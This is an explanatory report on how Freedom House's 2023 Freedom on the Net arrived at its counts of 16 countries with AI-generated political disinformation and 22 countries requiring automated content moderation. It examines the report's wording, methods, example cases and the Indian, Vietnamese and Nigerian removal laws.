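# Freedom House's counts of countries where AI is used for disinformation and censorship

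## How Freedom House produced the two counts

Freedom House is a Washington-based nonprofit, founded in 1941, that reports on political rights and civil liberties worldwide. It publishes two annual surveys, *Freedom in the World* and *Freedom on the Net* (Time, 2023). *Freedom on the Net* examines human rights online, covering whether people can access the internet, what governments block or remove, and what happens to people because of what they post. It scores each country it covers from 0 (least free) to 100 (most free).

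Freedom House published the thirteenth edition of *Freedom on the Net* on 4 October 2023. *The Repressive Power of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the booklet that summarises it, covers 70 countries with 88 percent of the world's internet users. More than 85 analysts and advisers contributed. The edition assesses events from June 2022 to May 2023, so it includes only the first six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

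In the booklet's main essay, which is about AI, Freedom House counts at least 16 countries where people used generative AI (software that produces text, images, audio or video on request) to distort political or social information. It also counts at least 22 countries that required social media companies, directly or indirectly, to use automated content moderation, in which software finds and removes posts without a person reviewing each one.

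### The wording of the counts

Freedom House published both figures in a booklet, a web version and a press release, and the wording varies. The booklet has a page of key findings followed by the essay. The web version is *The Repressive Power of Artificial Intelligence* (Funk, Shahbaz and Vesteinsson, 2023), and the press release is *Advances in Artificial Intelligence Are Amplifying a Crisis for Human Rights Online* (Freedom House, 2023).

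| Place | Generative AI | Automated moderation |
|---|---|---|
| Body of the essay | 16 countries, "to distort information on political or social issues" | 22 countries; companies "required", explicitly or through tight removal deadlines, to use "automated systems" |
| Key findings, booklet | 16 countries, "to sow doubt, smear opponents, or influence public debate" | 22 countries; laws "mandate or incentivize" the use of machine learning |
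| Key findings, web version | Same as the booklet | 21 countries; otherwise the same as the booklet |
| Press release | Same as the booklet | 22 countries; laws "mandate" the use of machine learning |

The test for the 16 countries is stricter in the body of the essay, because a picture that everybody knows is artificial can influence public debate, but it is harder to say that it distorts information. No version specifies that the users were governments. The 16 is a count of countries where somebody used the tools, who could be a state broadcaster, a candidate's campaign or an unidentified person. A hurried reader could easily think it counts governments, because the same key finding opens with the 47 governments that deployed commentators to manipulate online discussion in their favour, and a graphic in the booklet prints 47 and 16 side by side.

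Allie Funk and Kian Vesteinsson, who helped write the essay, both referred more loosely to 16 "examples" in an interview that Hendrix published as *Artificial Intelligence as a Tool of Repression* (2023) on the day the edition came out. The booklet's graphic labels the 16 as countries, so a country with several incidents presumably counts once.

The differences matter more for the count of 22 countries. A law that gives a platform one day to take down a post does not require it to use software, though the platform may have no other practical way to comply. The essay counts such laws together with explicit requirements and gives no breakdown between them. The press release uses only the word "mandate", so anyone who read nothing else would think that 22 countries explicitly require machine learning by law. "Machine learning" is also narrower than "automated systems", since a filter that checks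 uploads against a list of known files is automated but may not use machine learning.

The figure of 21 in the web version is unexplained. The body of the same page, the booklet and the press release all give 22. The page's only correction notice, from November 2023, concerns a video company. The 21 seems to come from an earlier or later tally, and 22 is better supported.

### How countries get their scores

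Most of the work behind *Freedom on the Net* goes into scoring countries. Freedom House's *Methodology Questions* (2023) sets out 21 questions in three categories: obstacles to access (five questions, 25 points), limits on content (eight questions, 35 points) and violations of user rights (eight questions, 40 points). Researchers use nearly 100 subquestions as a guide to what to consider. The subquestions carry no points, and not all of them apply to every country. A country's score is the sum of its points, and more points mean a freer situation.

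In January or February, months before the coverage period ends, Freedom House staff begin inviting at least one researcher or organisation to write the report on each country and train them in the method. Vesteinsson told Hendrix that these contributors include activists, journalists and lawyers. They work from inside the country where that is safe, and otherwise Freedom House uses someone in exile or in the diaspora. Researchers for 19 of the 70 countries, including China, India, Kenya and Pakistan, wished to remain anonymous.

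The author submits a draft and then attends a ratings review meeting for the region, where participants criticise the draft scores and adjust them according to set coding guidelines. Staff then edit and fact-check every country report and review all the scores again to make sure they are comparable between countries.

Freedom House rates a country Free if it scores 70 or more in total, Partly Free if it scores 40 to 69, and Not Free if it scores 39 or less. In 2023 it rated 17 countries Free, 32 Partly Free and 21 Not Free. Hungary, with 69, was one point short of Free, and Thailand, with 39, was one point short of Partly Free.

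This procedure does not produce either AI count. The term "artificial intelligence" occurs once in the checklist, in a subquestion about surveillance. A subquestion under B1, on blocking and filtering, covers states that procure technology to automate censorship or compel service providers to do so. Question B5 covers whether governments or other powerful actors control or manipulate online information, and one of its six subquestions mentions automated systems that amplify favoured narratives. But B5 is worth four points in total, which must also reflect state media, bribes to journalists and official instructions to editors. No question covers the use of generative AI to mislead the public or laws that oblige platforms to automate their moderation.

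A country's score doesn't reliably show whether it is one of the 16. The booklet's cases of AI-made or AI-altered political content include the United States and France, which each scored 76 and are rated Free, and Pakistan, which scored 26.

### The Key Internet Controls

Alongside the scores, Freedom House keeps a simpler record. Freedom House's *Key Internet Controls 2023* (2023) presents a fixed list of nine forms of online control, each of which is either present or absent in a country. The nine are:

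- blocking of social media or communications platforms
- blocking of websites with political, social or religious content
- deliberate disruption of networks
- pro-government commentators who manipulate online discussions
- a new law or directive that increases censorship or punishment
- a new law or directive that increases surveillance or restricts anonymity
- arrest, imprisonment or prolonged detention of users for political or social content
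- physical attacks on users, including killings
- technical attacks on government critics or human rights organisations

Freedom House marks a country for an internet control if it occurred at least once during the coverage period, so a single brief shutdown counts for as much as a year of shutdowns. It marked China for all nine controls and Argentina for none.

The count of 47 governments with commentators comes from this list. Freedom House has kept such records for years, so it could also report that the number had doubled in a decade. It gave no earlier figure for either AI count.

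By coincidence, the 2023 totals in the table of controls also include a 16 and a 22. Governments disrupted internet connections in 16 countries and blocked social media or communications platforms in 22. These findings are separate from the AI counts, and nothing suggests that the countries are the same.

The list in Freedom House's *Key Internet Controls 2025* (2025) has six items instead of the previous nine. Freedom House attributed the reduction to budget constraints.

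### Figures gathered for one essay

Freedom House staff compiled the two AI counts for the main essay of a single year. The counts are not part of the scores or the Key Internet Controls. According to a note in Freedom House's *Acknowledgements* (2023), the organisation "identified several ways in which AI exacerbated digital repression" and then collected the relevant information across all 70 countries. Some of it came from the country reports. Staff also did their own research and drew on outside organisations, including the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms from AI; NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites; Graphika, a research firm that traces influence campaigns; and the OECD AI Policy Observatory, which collects national AI policies. The note also credits the Open Observatory of Network Interference, a project that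 measures blocking, and the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare.

Freedom House does not say in the note which sources it used for which finding. An incident catalogue would clearly be useful for the count of 16 countries and a policy collection for the count of 22, but that is an inference from what these organisations do. Freedom House also does not say whether the country authors checked the AI counts. It describes the regional meetings as a review of scores, and for the essay it mentions only collection and analysis by staff. The two counts may therefore have had less outside scrutiny than the scores in the same booklet.

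The count of 16 countries depends on someone having noticed the content and recognised it as AI-made. Freedom House considered the figure "likely an undercount", because many AI companies did not require labels and researchers, journalists and fact-checkers had trouble verifying what was synthetic. Vesteinsson made the same point to Hendrix, adding that chatbot text was becoming hard to tell from human writing. Such a count could easily miss a country with few fact-checkers, or with few who work in a language that international researchers read. It could also wrongly include a country, because an ordinary edited recording may be mistaken for a synthetic one, but Freedom House does not discuss that possibility in connection with its total.

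The count of 22 countries depends much less on detection, since laws are normally public. The difficulty is in classifying the laws, because Freedom House has to decide how short a deadline for removing content must be before it amounts to a requirement to automate.

Both totals also cover only the 70 countries in the survey, of which they make up about 23 and 31 percent. Freedom House chose these countries to illustrate improvements and declines in internet freedom under a variety of political systems, not at random, so the percentages cannot simply be extended to the rest of the world. If the individual cases are correct, "at least 16 countries" is still true worldwide.

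### The funders

Ten organisations funded the 2023 edition: Amazon, the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the Dutch Postcode Lottery, Google, the Hurford Foundation, the Internet Society, Lilly Endowment, the New York Community Trust, the US State Department's Bureau of Democracy, Human Rights, and Labor, and Verizon. Freedom House says it is committed to editorial independence and that its donors "do not influence the organization's research priorities, report findings, or policy recommendations."

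Several of these donors have a stake in the subject. Google makes generative AI and owns YouTube, which is subject to removal laws, and the United States is one of the 70 countries assessed. Funk and colleagues did not obviously spare these donors. They criticised Google, Amazon's Twitch and other companies for dismissing staff who worked on elections, AI ethics or content moderation, and they used the campaigns of two US presidential candidates as examples of AI-generated smears. They also called the Biden administration "a global leader" for its order on commercial spyware. This does not settle whether funding affected the choice of topic.

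### The data file

The web version of the essay offers three spreadsheets for download: one with the country scores, one with the Key Internet Controls, and one called "2023 Data for Essay and Graphics". Freedom House says these downloads include country-specific data and sources for the essay. The essay spreadsheet should therefore list the 16 countries and the 22 countries by name, with the evidence for each.

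The essay doesn't list all the countries in either group. It describes some incidents for the 16 and discusses laws in India, Vietnam and Nigeria to illustrate the 22. Reporters seem to have had more information. The Angolan technology site Menos Fios named China, France, Brazil, the United Kingdom, the United States and Canada among the 16, but the essay has no British or Canadian example. The names may have come from the spreadsheet, one of the regional press releases or Freedom House directly.

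Freedom House does not mention coding rules in its description of the download, and it gives none for the AI counts in the essay, the methodology or the checklist. The table of Key Internet Controls, by contrast, uses a standard of one occurrence. For the count of 16 countries, it is unknown whether one clip was enough, whether a clip needed a minimum audience, or whether a case counted if experts disagreed about the use of AI.

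It is also unclear which country a foreign campaign counts toward. Graphika found that AI-made news videos promoting the Chinese Communist Party came from an invented station aimed at viewers in the United States. That campaign could put China, the United States, or both on the list.

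## Evidence from reported incidents: AI-generated political content in 16 countries

One documented case seems to have been enough to put a country in the 16-country count. Freedom House published no threshold, but when Hendrix asked for examples from the 16 countries, Vesteinsson offered three, and each was a single item: an audio clip in Nigeria, a video in Pakistan and a deepfake in Brazil. (A deepfake is a picture, video or recording, usually the product of AI, that convincingly shows something that never happened.)

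To count, the material had to be text, images or audio generated or altered with AI, and it had to distort information on a political or social issue. Judging by the cases, neither the size of the audience nor the effect on it mattered. A country would add one to the total whether a state broadcaster put out fake bulletins all year or an anonymous person put out one convincing clip.

### Who used the material

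The essay and its graphic on disinformation describe nine cases clearly enough to sort them by who was responsible.

| Place and date | Material | Who used it |
|---|---|---|
| Venezuela, early 2023 | Videos of news anchors from an invented international channel, with pro-government messages | State media |
| United States (as the audience) | Videos from an invented station, Wolf News, promoting the Chinese Communist Party | A pro-Beijing campaign |
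| Pakistan, May 2023 | A video that includes an artificial image of a woman facing riot police | Former prime minister Imran Khan |
| United States, 2023 | Videos attacking rival Republican presidential candidates | Accounts affiliated with the Trump and DeSantis campaigns |
| Kyrgyzstan | A network of bots that created 150 fake profiles a day | A group involved in party propaganda |
| United States, February 2023 | A video of President Biden appearing to make transphobic comments | Unknown |
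| Nigeria, February 2023 | An audio clip of an opposition presidential candidate appearing to plan election fraud | Unknown |
| Brazil, October 2022 | A video of a trusted news outlet appearing to report that President Bolsonaro led the polls | Unknown |
| France, March 2023 | An image of police beating an elderly man | Unknown |

Venezuela is the only country in the table where a government body clearly distributed the material. The Wolf News videos served the Chinese Communist Party, and Gizmodo's *Generative AI Is the Newest Tool in the Dictator’s Handbook* (2023) attributes their spread to pro-China bot accounts. Freedom House does not say that the Chinese government commissioned them.

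Khan was out of office and in conflict with Pakistan's military-backed establishment when he posted his video, so this material came from an opponent of those in power. According to Gizmodo, most of the video shows his supporters chanting and holding signs with his face on them. Only the still at the end came from an image generator. Khan posted it with a complaint about how the security forces had treated women.

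The video attacking Trump also mixed real and artificial material, placing three fabricated images of him embracing Anthony Fauci, who had led the federal response to COVID-19, beside three genuine photographs. Trump's side used imitation voices of George Soros, Adolf Hitler and the Devil to mock the launch of DeSantis's campaign. Hardly anyone would take that for a real recording, and it is doubtful whether such satire "distorts information". The fabricated images of Fauci more clearly do, so the United States would belong in the count even without the satire.

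The Kyrgyz case is different because AI was used for the accounts, and not necessarily for the messages they posted. Political parties hired bloggers and high school students to post propaganda, and one group reportedly paid $350,000 for the bot network.

In the last four cases, knowing who stood to gain does not establish who made the content. The Brazilian video flattered the sitting president before a presidential run-off, and the Nigerian clip damaged an opposition candidate, but an enthusiastic supporter could have made either one without instruction from a campaign, as could a foreign group. The French image often circulated with comments disparaging President Macron, which indicate the views of some people who shared it but are little help in identifying who made it.

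Two of the nine cases are therefore the work of a state or of a campaign aligned with one, three come from party politics, and four have no known author. These proportions can't be applied to the full list, because the nine cases cover only seven countries, or eight if Wolf News counts toward China, and Freedom House presumably chose them as good illustrations. Governments may also have covertly produced some of the unattributed material. The published cases support a much smaller claim about governments than the number 16 suggests, namely that one country's state media used AI-generated anchors and somebody did the same in the interest of another government.

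### The 47 governments

Freedom House's figure of 47 is a count of governments whose commentators use deceptive or covert methods. These commentators may be officials, hired contractors or party loyalists, and they need not use AI. Myanmar's military ordered thousands of soldiers to spread its messages and harass its critics. In Costa Rica, which Freedom House rates highly, the health minister resigned in February 2023 after it emerged that she had paid someone to harass journalists.

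Freedom House estimates that 68 percent of the world's internet users live in countries where the authorities use such commentators. It gives no similar figure for the 16 countries with AI-generated political content.

Freedom House linked the two figures because it expected the commentators to adopt the new tools. It predicted that networks of people who already knew how to distribute propaganda would "undoubtedly" come to rely more on software that could write and illustrate it. It wrote that humans still did much of the work during the period it studied, and that generative AI was "slowly beginning" to enhance it.

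Freedom House also reported that scores on question B5, its manipulation indicator, had fallen more over ten years than scores on any other question. This is evidence that manipulation is a growing problem, but generative AI cannot have caused most of the decline, because nearly all of those ten years came before ChatGPT.

The examples in the graphic that shows both numbers make the difference even less clear. The graphic's title is about harnessing AI, but only three of its five examples, those from Brazil, France and Kyrgyzstan, involve AI. The other two are the soldiers in Myanmar and a network of accounts in Angola run by Mind Force, an Israeli company. The accounts supported Angola's ruling party, and an employee of the company said publicly that the government was a client. Menos Fios presented the Angolan network as an example of disinformation that uses AI, but Freedom House's description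 of the network doesn't mention AI.

### How others restated the figure

News reports that stayed close to the original wording were accurate. Time quoted the phrase from the key findings, which names no actor. A Reuters story, published in Daily Sabah as *Report warns AI supercharging online disinformation, censorship* (2023), used the stricter wording from the body of the essay, gave the months the count covered and added that the number was probably too low.

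Gizmodo reported that "political leaders in at least 16 countries" had deployed deepfakes. Freedom House had not said that leaders were responsible in all 16, and in at least two of the countries that Vesteinsson named, Nigeria and Brazil, the only known material is by unknown authors. The word "deepfakes" is also too narrow, since the count includes AI-generated text. The headline refers to dictators, but the article's main examples are an opposition leader in Pakistan and two candidates in an American primary.

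Advocacy and policy organisations sometimes made a broader version of the same mistake. World Movement for Democracy's *New Freedom on the Net Report* (2023) attributes the worldwide decline in internet freedom largely to authoritarian governments that used AI for disinformation while tightening censorship. This explanation fits poorly with the year's worst decline, in Iran, where the authorities shut down connections, blocked WhatsApp and Instagram, and increased surveillance. Freedom House itself described the year as one of "crude digital repression".

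Capacity4dev's *Freedom on the Net 2023*, a summary on a European Union website, mentions the 47 governments immediately after the threat of generative AI, so a reader could easily conclude that the 47 used AI. The summary follows the order of Freedom House's own key findings, so the ambiguity comes partly from the original.

A June policy text by the National Endowment for Democracy (2024) says that authorities in countries including Russia, China, Iran and Venezuela were experimenting with generative AI to manipulate information. Because it names the governments and alleges a purpose, others can check the claim against evidence about each government. Of these four countries, only Venezuela and perhaps China match an AI case in Freedom House's essay. The essay's Russian examples, such as a network that imitated European news sites, involve older methods.

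### Which countries are on the list

Menos Fios named six countries. The essay or its graphic includes a case for each of France, Brazil and the United States, and Wolf News could explain China's inclusion. Neither includes a case for the United Kingdom or Canada.

Freedom House's country reports are of little help in finding the missing cases. The report *United Kingdom* gives the country full marks on the manipulation indicator. It discusses networks of fake accounts from China and Iran, and doctored videos that the Conservative Party shared in 2019, but does not mention AI-generated content under that indicator.

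The country reports do not record every case, so this does not count against the British entry. Freedom House's report on France gives the country three points out of four for the same question. It discusses Russian imitations of news sites and an old network of accounts linked to the French military, but not the image of police beating an elderly man that appears in the main essay's graphic. A country can therefore be among the 16 even if its own report has nothing on the subject under B5.

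Tech Newsday's *Generative AI increasingly used for threats to Canadian democracy* (2023) covers a report in which the Communications Security Establishment, Canada's signals intelligence agency, said that hostile actors were increasingly using generative AI to influence elections, including in Canada. The report came out in December 2023, six months after Freedom House's coverage period ended, and its general warning is not evidence of a specific incident. The Canadian and British entries remain plausible but unconfirmed.

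### Missed cases

Freedom House called its count of 16 countries an undercount, mainly because AI-generated content is hard to recognise. The named cases support this. Almost all are pictures, videos or recordings, in which a strange hand or voice may reveal the use of AI. None is clearly political text from a chatbot, although text was the easiest content to produce and the count was supposed to include it. This is probably because investigators failed to recognise such text, not because nobody used it.

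In the same passage, Freedom House also says that governments and their contractors need time to adopt new technology, and that the early dominance of English-language tools may have slowed adoption elsewhere. If so, the true number of countries was low as well as the recorded one. Freedom House adds that investigators often cannot trace AI-generated material to its creator. That matters a great deal for a count of governments, but less for this count, because a country could be included in the 16 even if nobody knew who was responsible.

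According to Tech Newsday, the Canadian agency judged that synthetic content about national elections would "almost certainly" increase over the following two years and become harder to identify. A later count made in the same way could therefore miss a larger share of cases, even if its total rose.

### False alarms

Investigators can also make the opposite mistake and take genuine material for AI. In April 2023, recordings of Palanivel Thiagarajan, a prominent official of the ruling party in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, disparaging his colleagues were leaked. Thiagarajan said they were machine-generated, but independent researchers concluded that at least one was authentic. Gizmodo reported that the audio was real, which goes a little further than the researchers did.

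In Ethiopia the same month, state-affiliated media released audio that supposedly tied a militia to the killing of a governing party member in the Amhara region. One organisation published a report saying that the recordings were manipulated with AI, but a fact-checking group then accused that organisation of being fake. Freedom House leaves open whether this was another case of state-linked media using AI to mislead the public or whether the claim about AI was false.

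Once people know that convincing fakes exist, a politician or business can try to dismiss an embarrassing recording as one of them. Researchers call this advantage the "liar's dividend". An article on a Social Science Research Council website describes how Tesla's lawyers suggested in court that a video of Elon Musk was a deepfake, and how a pro-Kremlin Telegram channel and Facebook pages in Bulgaria labelled an official photograph of the prime minister as fake. Researchers cited by Gizmodo say a mistaken belief that a video of President Ali Bongo was artificial may have helped start an uprising in Gabon.

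Freedom House reasonably treats these incidents as a harm of generative AI, but they also affect the reliability of its count. Each country counts once, so if only one case supports a country's inclusion, a wrong judgement about that case can add the country or remove it. For example, the essay does not explain how anyone established that AI was involved in the Nigerian clip. The United States' inclusion is more secure because several separate cases support it. There is no sign that Freedom House counted India or Ethiopia because of the disputed recordings, and the undercount is probably the larger error. Still, "at least 16" is a reliable minimum only if the evidence for every country is sound.

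### The correction about Synthesia

On 21 November 2023, Freedom House corrected its account of the Venezuelan videos. The videos were made with a tool sold by Synthesia, a British company whose software combines machine learning with footage of paid actors to make artificial presenters. The original essay said that Synthesia had produced the videos, and a caption said that the company had created the invented channel, House of News Español. The corrected text says that clients used Synthesia's tool to make the broadcast, which the company described as a violation of its terms of service.

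The booklet still has the old wording in both places. Gizmodo also updated its article to clarify the company's role. Vesteinsson had made the same distinction less sharply in the interview with Hendrix. He called the company's products innocuous and said they had legitimate uses, such as livening up staff training, but he also spoke of videos "produced by Synthesia".

The correction does not affect the total, because Venezuelan state media distributed the videos regardless of who made them. It does change who bears responsibility, since a company that writes propaganda for a government takes part in the campaign, whereas one whose customer breaks its rules has an enforcement problem. Synthesia told Gizmodo that it had a moderation policy and technology intended to prevent misuse.

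### Scale and effect

The 16-country count does not measure how much AI-generated content circulated or whether it changed anyone's mind. Freedom House comments on reach in some cases, and says the Wolf News videos, which are among its main examples, were of poor quality and did not reach a significant audience.

Freedom House argues that even an obvious fake can do harm by weakening trust in elections, drowning out reliable reporting and leading journalists to censor themselves. These effects are plausible, but the essay does not measure them.

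Its best example of the point is a video that needed no AI, only ordinary editing and a powerful person willing to repeat its message. The video, which was widely shared during Turkey's 2023 election, used spliced clips to suggest that an outlawed Kurdish militant group supported the opposition candidate, Kemal Kılıçdaroğlu. President Erdoğan insisted that the video was substantially true while apparently acknowledging that someone might have doctored it.

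A study of France's 2022 presidential election comes closer to testing the effect of disinformation. The research group EU DisinfoLab collected 169 debunkings by fact-checkers and concluded that none of the false stories had been big enough to alter the integrity of the vote, according to Freedom House's report on France. The study covers disinformation in general, and the election took place two months before the coverage period began. But it shows that a country can have many documented cases without a documented effect on the result.

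Figures from 2024 suggest that AI accounted for a small part of disinformation. The European Digital Media Observatory, a network of fact-checkers and researchers, found AI-generated content in about 4 percent of the false narratives it detected in June of that year. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed 78 deepfakes from elections around the world and found that about half were not meant to deceive. They thought people could have made much of the deceptive material cheaply without AI. In its 2024 report, Freedom House also judged AI's impact to be limited. The 4 percent figure has the same weakness as the count of 16 countries, because fact-checkers can only classify what they recognise. None of these figures covers the tools available now.

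AI companies can see what their customers ask for. In May 2024 OpenAI published its first report on influence operations that used its products. It had found five covert networks, including some from Russia, China, Iran and Israel, according to MIT Technology Review's *Propagandists are using AI too*. The networks used the tools to write large numbers of social media comments in several languages and to turn news articles into Facebook posts. Freedom House's named cases do not include this kind of text. A company's records are better evidence that AI was used than a fact-checker's impression of the finished post, but they cover only that company's products and do not show how readers responded.

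Beacken, Trauthig and Woolley (2026) compared Bolivia, Hungary, India, Nigeria, Tunisia and Turkey in *Generative AI, propaganda, and digital authoritarianism*. They write that political elites increasingly use generative AI for propaganda, but that how much and for what purposes varies by country. They criticise other scholars for assuming that AI will inevitably transform propaganda and for neglecting the political, economic and social conditions that shape it.

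Freedom House counts each country once, no matter how much AI-generated political content appears there. Nigeria was among the 16 in 2023 because of one anonymous audio clip, and it would still count as one country if every party there now used AI daily.

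## Evidence from laws: automated removal of content in 22 countries

The 22 countries include those whose laws name automated tools and those whose legal deadlines for removing content seemed too short to meet without such tools. Freedom House gives three examples. India's law names the tools, Nigeria's sets a deadline, and Vietnam's also sets a deadline, which officials there followed by explicitly demanding the use of AI.

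### What each wording counts

The key findings also include laws that only "incentivize" machine learning, a much looser test than "required" in the body of the essay. Almost any law that makes a platform liable for its users' posts gives it a reason to scan them, even if the law sets no deadline and doesn't mention software. If Freedom House had counted every such law, the total would probably be well above 22, since the same booklet records 45 countries where authorities forced the removal of content. Staff therefore probably applied a rule closer to the wording in the body.

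The key findings are stricter in another respect, because they count a country only if the software has to remove "disfavored political, social, and religious speech". The body of the report covers content moderation in general, and Freedom House adds that the laws in "many countries" ban speech that human rights standards should protect. A country that made platforms scan only for images of child abuse would count under the description in the body but not under the one in the key findings.

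Later versions diverged further. Freedom House's *Advances In AI are Compounding Internet Freedom's Decline* (2023), an article from the day after publication, states that platforms in the 22 countries "are required to use automated systems" but does not mention deadlines. Time wrote that laws in 22 countries require platforms to remove content considered unacceptable for political, social or religious reasons, but did not mention automation.

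### India's rule 4(4)

India's Information Technology Rules of 2021 are the essay's main example of an explicit requirement. The relevant provision, rule 4(4), applies only to a "significant social media intermediary", meaning a platform with more registered users in India than a threshold set by the government. According to the text on itlaw.in, such a platform "shall endeavour to deploy technology-based measures, including automated tools or other mechanisms" to identify two kinds of material:

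- depictions of rape or child sexual abuse
- anything "exactly identical in content" to material that the platform has already removed or disabled under rule 3(1)(d), which covers orders from courts and the government

Freedom House described rule 4(4) more broadly, writing that the rules "require" large platforms to use AI-based tools and that the content covered includes speech that could undermine public order, decency, morality or the country's sovereignty. But "endeavour" means a platform has to try, and "other mechanisms" lets it choose the means. Public order and morality are grounds for ordering a removal under rule 3(1)(d), but rule 4(4) does not direct platforms to search for new posts that might violate them.

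The softer verb was a deliberate change from a 2018 draft, under which every intermediary "shall deploy" automated tools against unlawful content of any kind. The Centre for Internet & Society (2021), an Indian research organisation, compared the two versions and concluded that the 2021 rule requires only best efforts. On this reading, India encouraged automated moderation in 2023 but did not strictly mandate it.

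Even so, India probably belongs in the count. Until February 2026, platforms there had 36 hours to comply with a removal order, and Freedom House counted Nigeria, which had a 48-hour limit.

Critics expected the rule to have much the same effect as a mandate. EFF, a US digital rights group, thought filters would probably lead to more takedowns, because the rules already encouraged platforms to remove too much. The Centre for Internet & Society had the same worry, citing evidence that platforms had taken down lawful material under the earlier 2011 rules. A platform that fails in its duties can lose its "safe harbour", the legal protection from liability for what users post, so it has good reason to treat a best-effort duty as a firm one.

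Rule 4(4) contains safeguards. The measures must be proportionate with regard to free speech and privacy, people must oversee them, and the platform must periodically review its tools for accuracy, fairness and bias. The Centre for Internet & Society objected that users had no way to appeal against an automated removal. Rule 4(8) gives users notice and a chance to dispute a decision when a platform removes something on its own initiative, but it does not mention the removals that matter most for political speech, those of copies of material that the authorities have ordered taken down.

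### The BBC documentary

In early 2023, Indian authorities ordered YouTube and Twitter to restrict access within India to a BBC documentary about communal violence in Gujarat in 2002, when Prime Minister Narendra Modi was the state's chief minister. The order named the film and did not itself involve AI.

Freedom House used the case because, it argued, once the government had ordered the restriction, the law also required the two platforms to scan for any further posts that shared the film. In its article the next day, it called the effect "perpetual censorship", because one order also covers copies uploaded later.

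This is an interpretation of the law, and Freedom House offers no evidence in the essay that either company ran such scans or that the scans found anything. The interpretation also goes a little beyond the text. The law required companies only to try to identify exact copies, so, read strictly, it would not cover a short clip or a recording of someone's television. It also applied only to copies of material removed under rule 3(1)(d), and Freedom House does not specify which power the authorities used against the film.

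The case still illustrates well how the second half of rule 4(4) works. Few people would object to a filter for images of child abuse, but once the same filter must also recognise whatever the government has ordered removed, officials can add a political documentary to it without passing a new law. Some people in India still saw the film, including students in Kolkata who held a screening in January 2023.

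### Vietnam and Nigeria

Vietnam's August 2022 regulations require platforms to remove "toxic" content within one day of being notified and allow the Ministry of Public Security to block platforms that do not comply. Freedom House says that "toxic" covers independent reporting and dissent as well as more innocuous speech. It argues that the threat of blocking encourages companies to remove too much, "at a pace only achievable through automation".

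Freedom House adds that Vietnamese authorities have since explicitly demanded that companies use AI to remove such content. This makes Vietnam the clearest of the three cases, although the essay does not establish whether the demand was legally binding. The difference may matter little to companies whose services the ministry can switch off.

Nigeria's code of practice, introduced in October 2022, gives companies 48 hours to remove content after a government agency notifies them. It followed a dispute in which President Muhammadu Buhari blocked Twitter for seven months because the company had deleted one of his posts, which appeared to threaten separatists with violence. Freedom House acknowledges that Nigeria has censored far less than India or Vietnam, and says it is unclear how far the code has been enforced since Bola Tinubu's election in February 2023.

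| Country | Removal deadline in 2023 | Automated tools |
|---|---|---|
| India | 36 hours | Named in the rules, as something large platforms should endeavour to use |
| Vietnam | One day | Demanded by the authorities after the regulations passed |
| Nigeria | 48 hours | Inferred from the deadline |

None of the three examples Freedom House chose to publish is a clear case of a law that orders platforms to use AI. The other 19 countries may include better examples.

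### Whether a short deadline compels automation

In Vietnam and Nigeria, the removal deadline runs from when the company receives a notice. By then an official has already found the post, so the company does not need software to find it. A reviewer spending five minutes on each notice could handle 96 in an eight-hour shift. Forty-eight hours is plenty of time for human review if the notices are few and each one identifies a particular post.

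The inference is much stronger when the notices are numerous or broad. Vietnamese authorities have reportedly compelled Meta to remove all criticism of specified Communist Party officials. Meta could not do that by hand, even in a month, because somebody would have to read everything that Vietnamese users post. In such a case, the duty to search forces a company to automate, and the deadline only makes it more urgent.

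Companies can also meet a deadline more easily by taking down whatever officials flag without examining it. In *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet*, the main essay of that year's *Freedom on the Net*, Vesteinsson (2026) expects a very short limit in India to push platforms towards removal because they have no time to evaluate the material. A tight deadline is therefore better evidence that a platform will remove too much than that it will use AI to remove content.

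Several democracies had equally tight limits during the 2023 coverage period. Germany's Network Enforcement Act gave large platforms 24 hours to remove manifestly unlawful content after a complaint, the same as Vietnam. The European Union's regulation on terrorist content allows one hour after an official order but rules out any obligation to use automated tools. If a tight deadline alone were enough for inclusion, the 22 countries would include Germany and the other four EU members in the survey (Estonia, France, Hungary and Italy).

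The essay does not say whether the count includes any of these five countries, and only its data file could show whether it does. Freedom House did not exempt democracies from criticism in general, since all five appear in the booklet's graphic on conventional censorship, alongside China and Iran. But the key findings refer to "disfavored" speech, so a reader would hardly expect Germany to be among the 22.

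The United States has since adopted the same 48-hour limit as the Nigerian code. The removal provisions of the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a law against sharing intimate images without consent, took effect in May 2026 and require platforms to act on valid requests within that time. Vesteinsson calls the law an important step against sexual abuse online, but says civil society organisations are concerned that it lacks safeguards against false reports.

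### Why Freedom House objects to these laws

Freedom House does not oppose automated moderation as such. The 2023 essay says that software has a "positive and supportive role" in detecting influence operations and in reviewing child abuse imagery and graphic violence, which traumatise human reviewers. Platforms around the world use such systems whether or not the law requires it.

Freedom House's objection depends on what the law bans. Where a country prohibits political, social or religious speech that human rights standards protect, requiring companies to automate removal makes censorship more efficient. Freedom House also argues that automation reduces the public anger that undemocratic leaders have to weigh against the benefits of censorship. When a company's software quietly removes a post, the user may not realise that the state was involved, so the removal causes less anger than a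 blocked website.

This is a sound reason to treat a Vietnamese deadline differently from a German one, even if both are 24 hours. But doing so requires judging each country's speech laws, and Freedom House does not say whether or how it did this for the count.

Even well-designed systems make mistakes. Freedom House notes that automated tools flag posts inconsistently or too often, especially those in slang or languages other than English. It recommends audits, openness about how the algorithms work, and a right to notice, explanation and appeal.

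### India's rules of February 2026

India has since made its law much stricter. The government announced new rules on 10 February 2026, and they took effect ten days later. Khaitan & Co's *Meity Notifies The IT Amendment Rules 2026* (2026) lists the main changes. Platforms now have 3 hours instead of 36 to act on a court order or a reasoned notice from the government, and 2 hours instead of 24 to remove non-consensual nudity or morphed images.

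The rules also replace "endeavour to deploy" in rule 4(4) with "deploy". *IT Act & Rules*, a set of questions and answers from India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, describes the new duty as "mandatory and proportionate" and says platforms will not lose their safe harbour by removing content with automated tools in compliance with the rules. The text still allows "other suitable mechanisms" instead of automated tools, but these are of little use to a platform that has three hours to act, day or night.

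Freedom House's description of India as a country that requires automation was an overstatement in 2023 but is now broadly correct. Freedom House has not repeated the count, so no total reflects the change.

By contrast, amendments that took effect three months earlier, on 15 November 2025, added safeguards to make removals under rule 3(1)(d) transparent, proportionate and accountable, according to Digital India, a government programme. Critics do not think the safeguards have worked. In August, Singh (2026) reported in *'Bid to eliminate the messenger'* that officials were making Meta and X take down posts by journalists, activists and political parties with little transparency or legal recourse.

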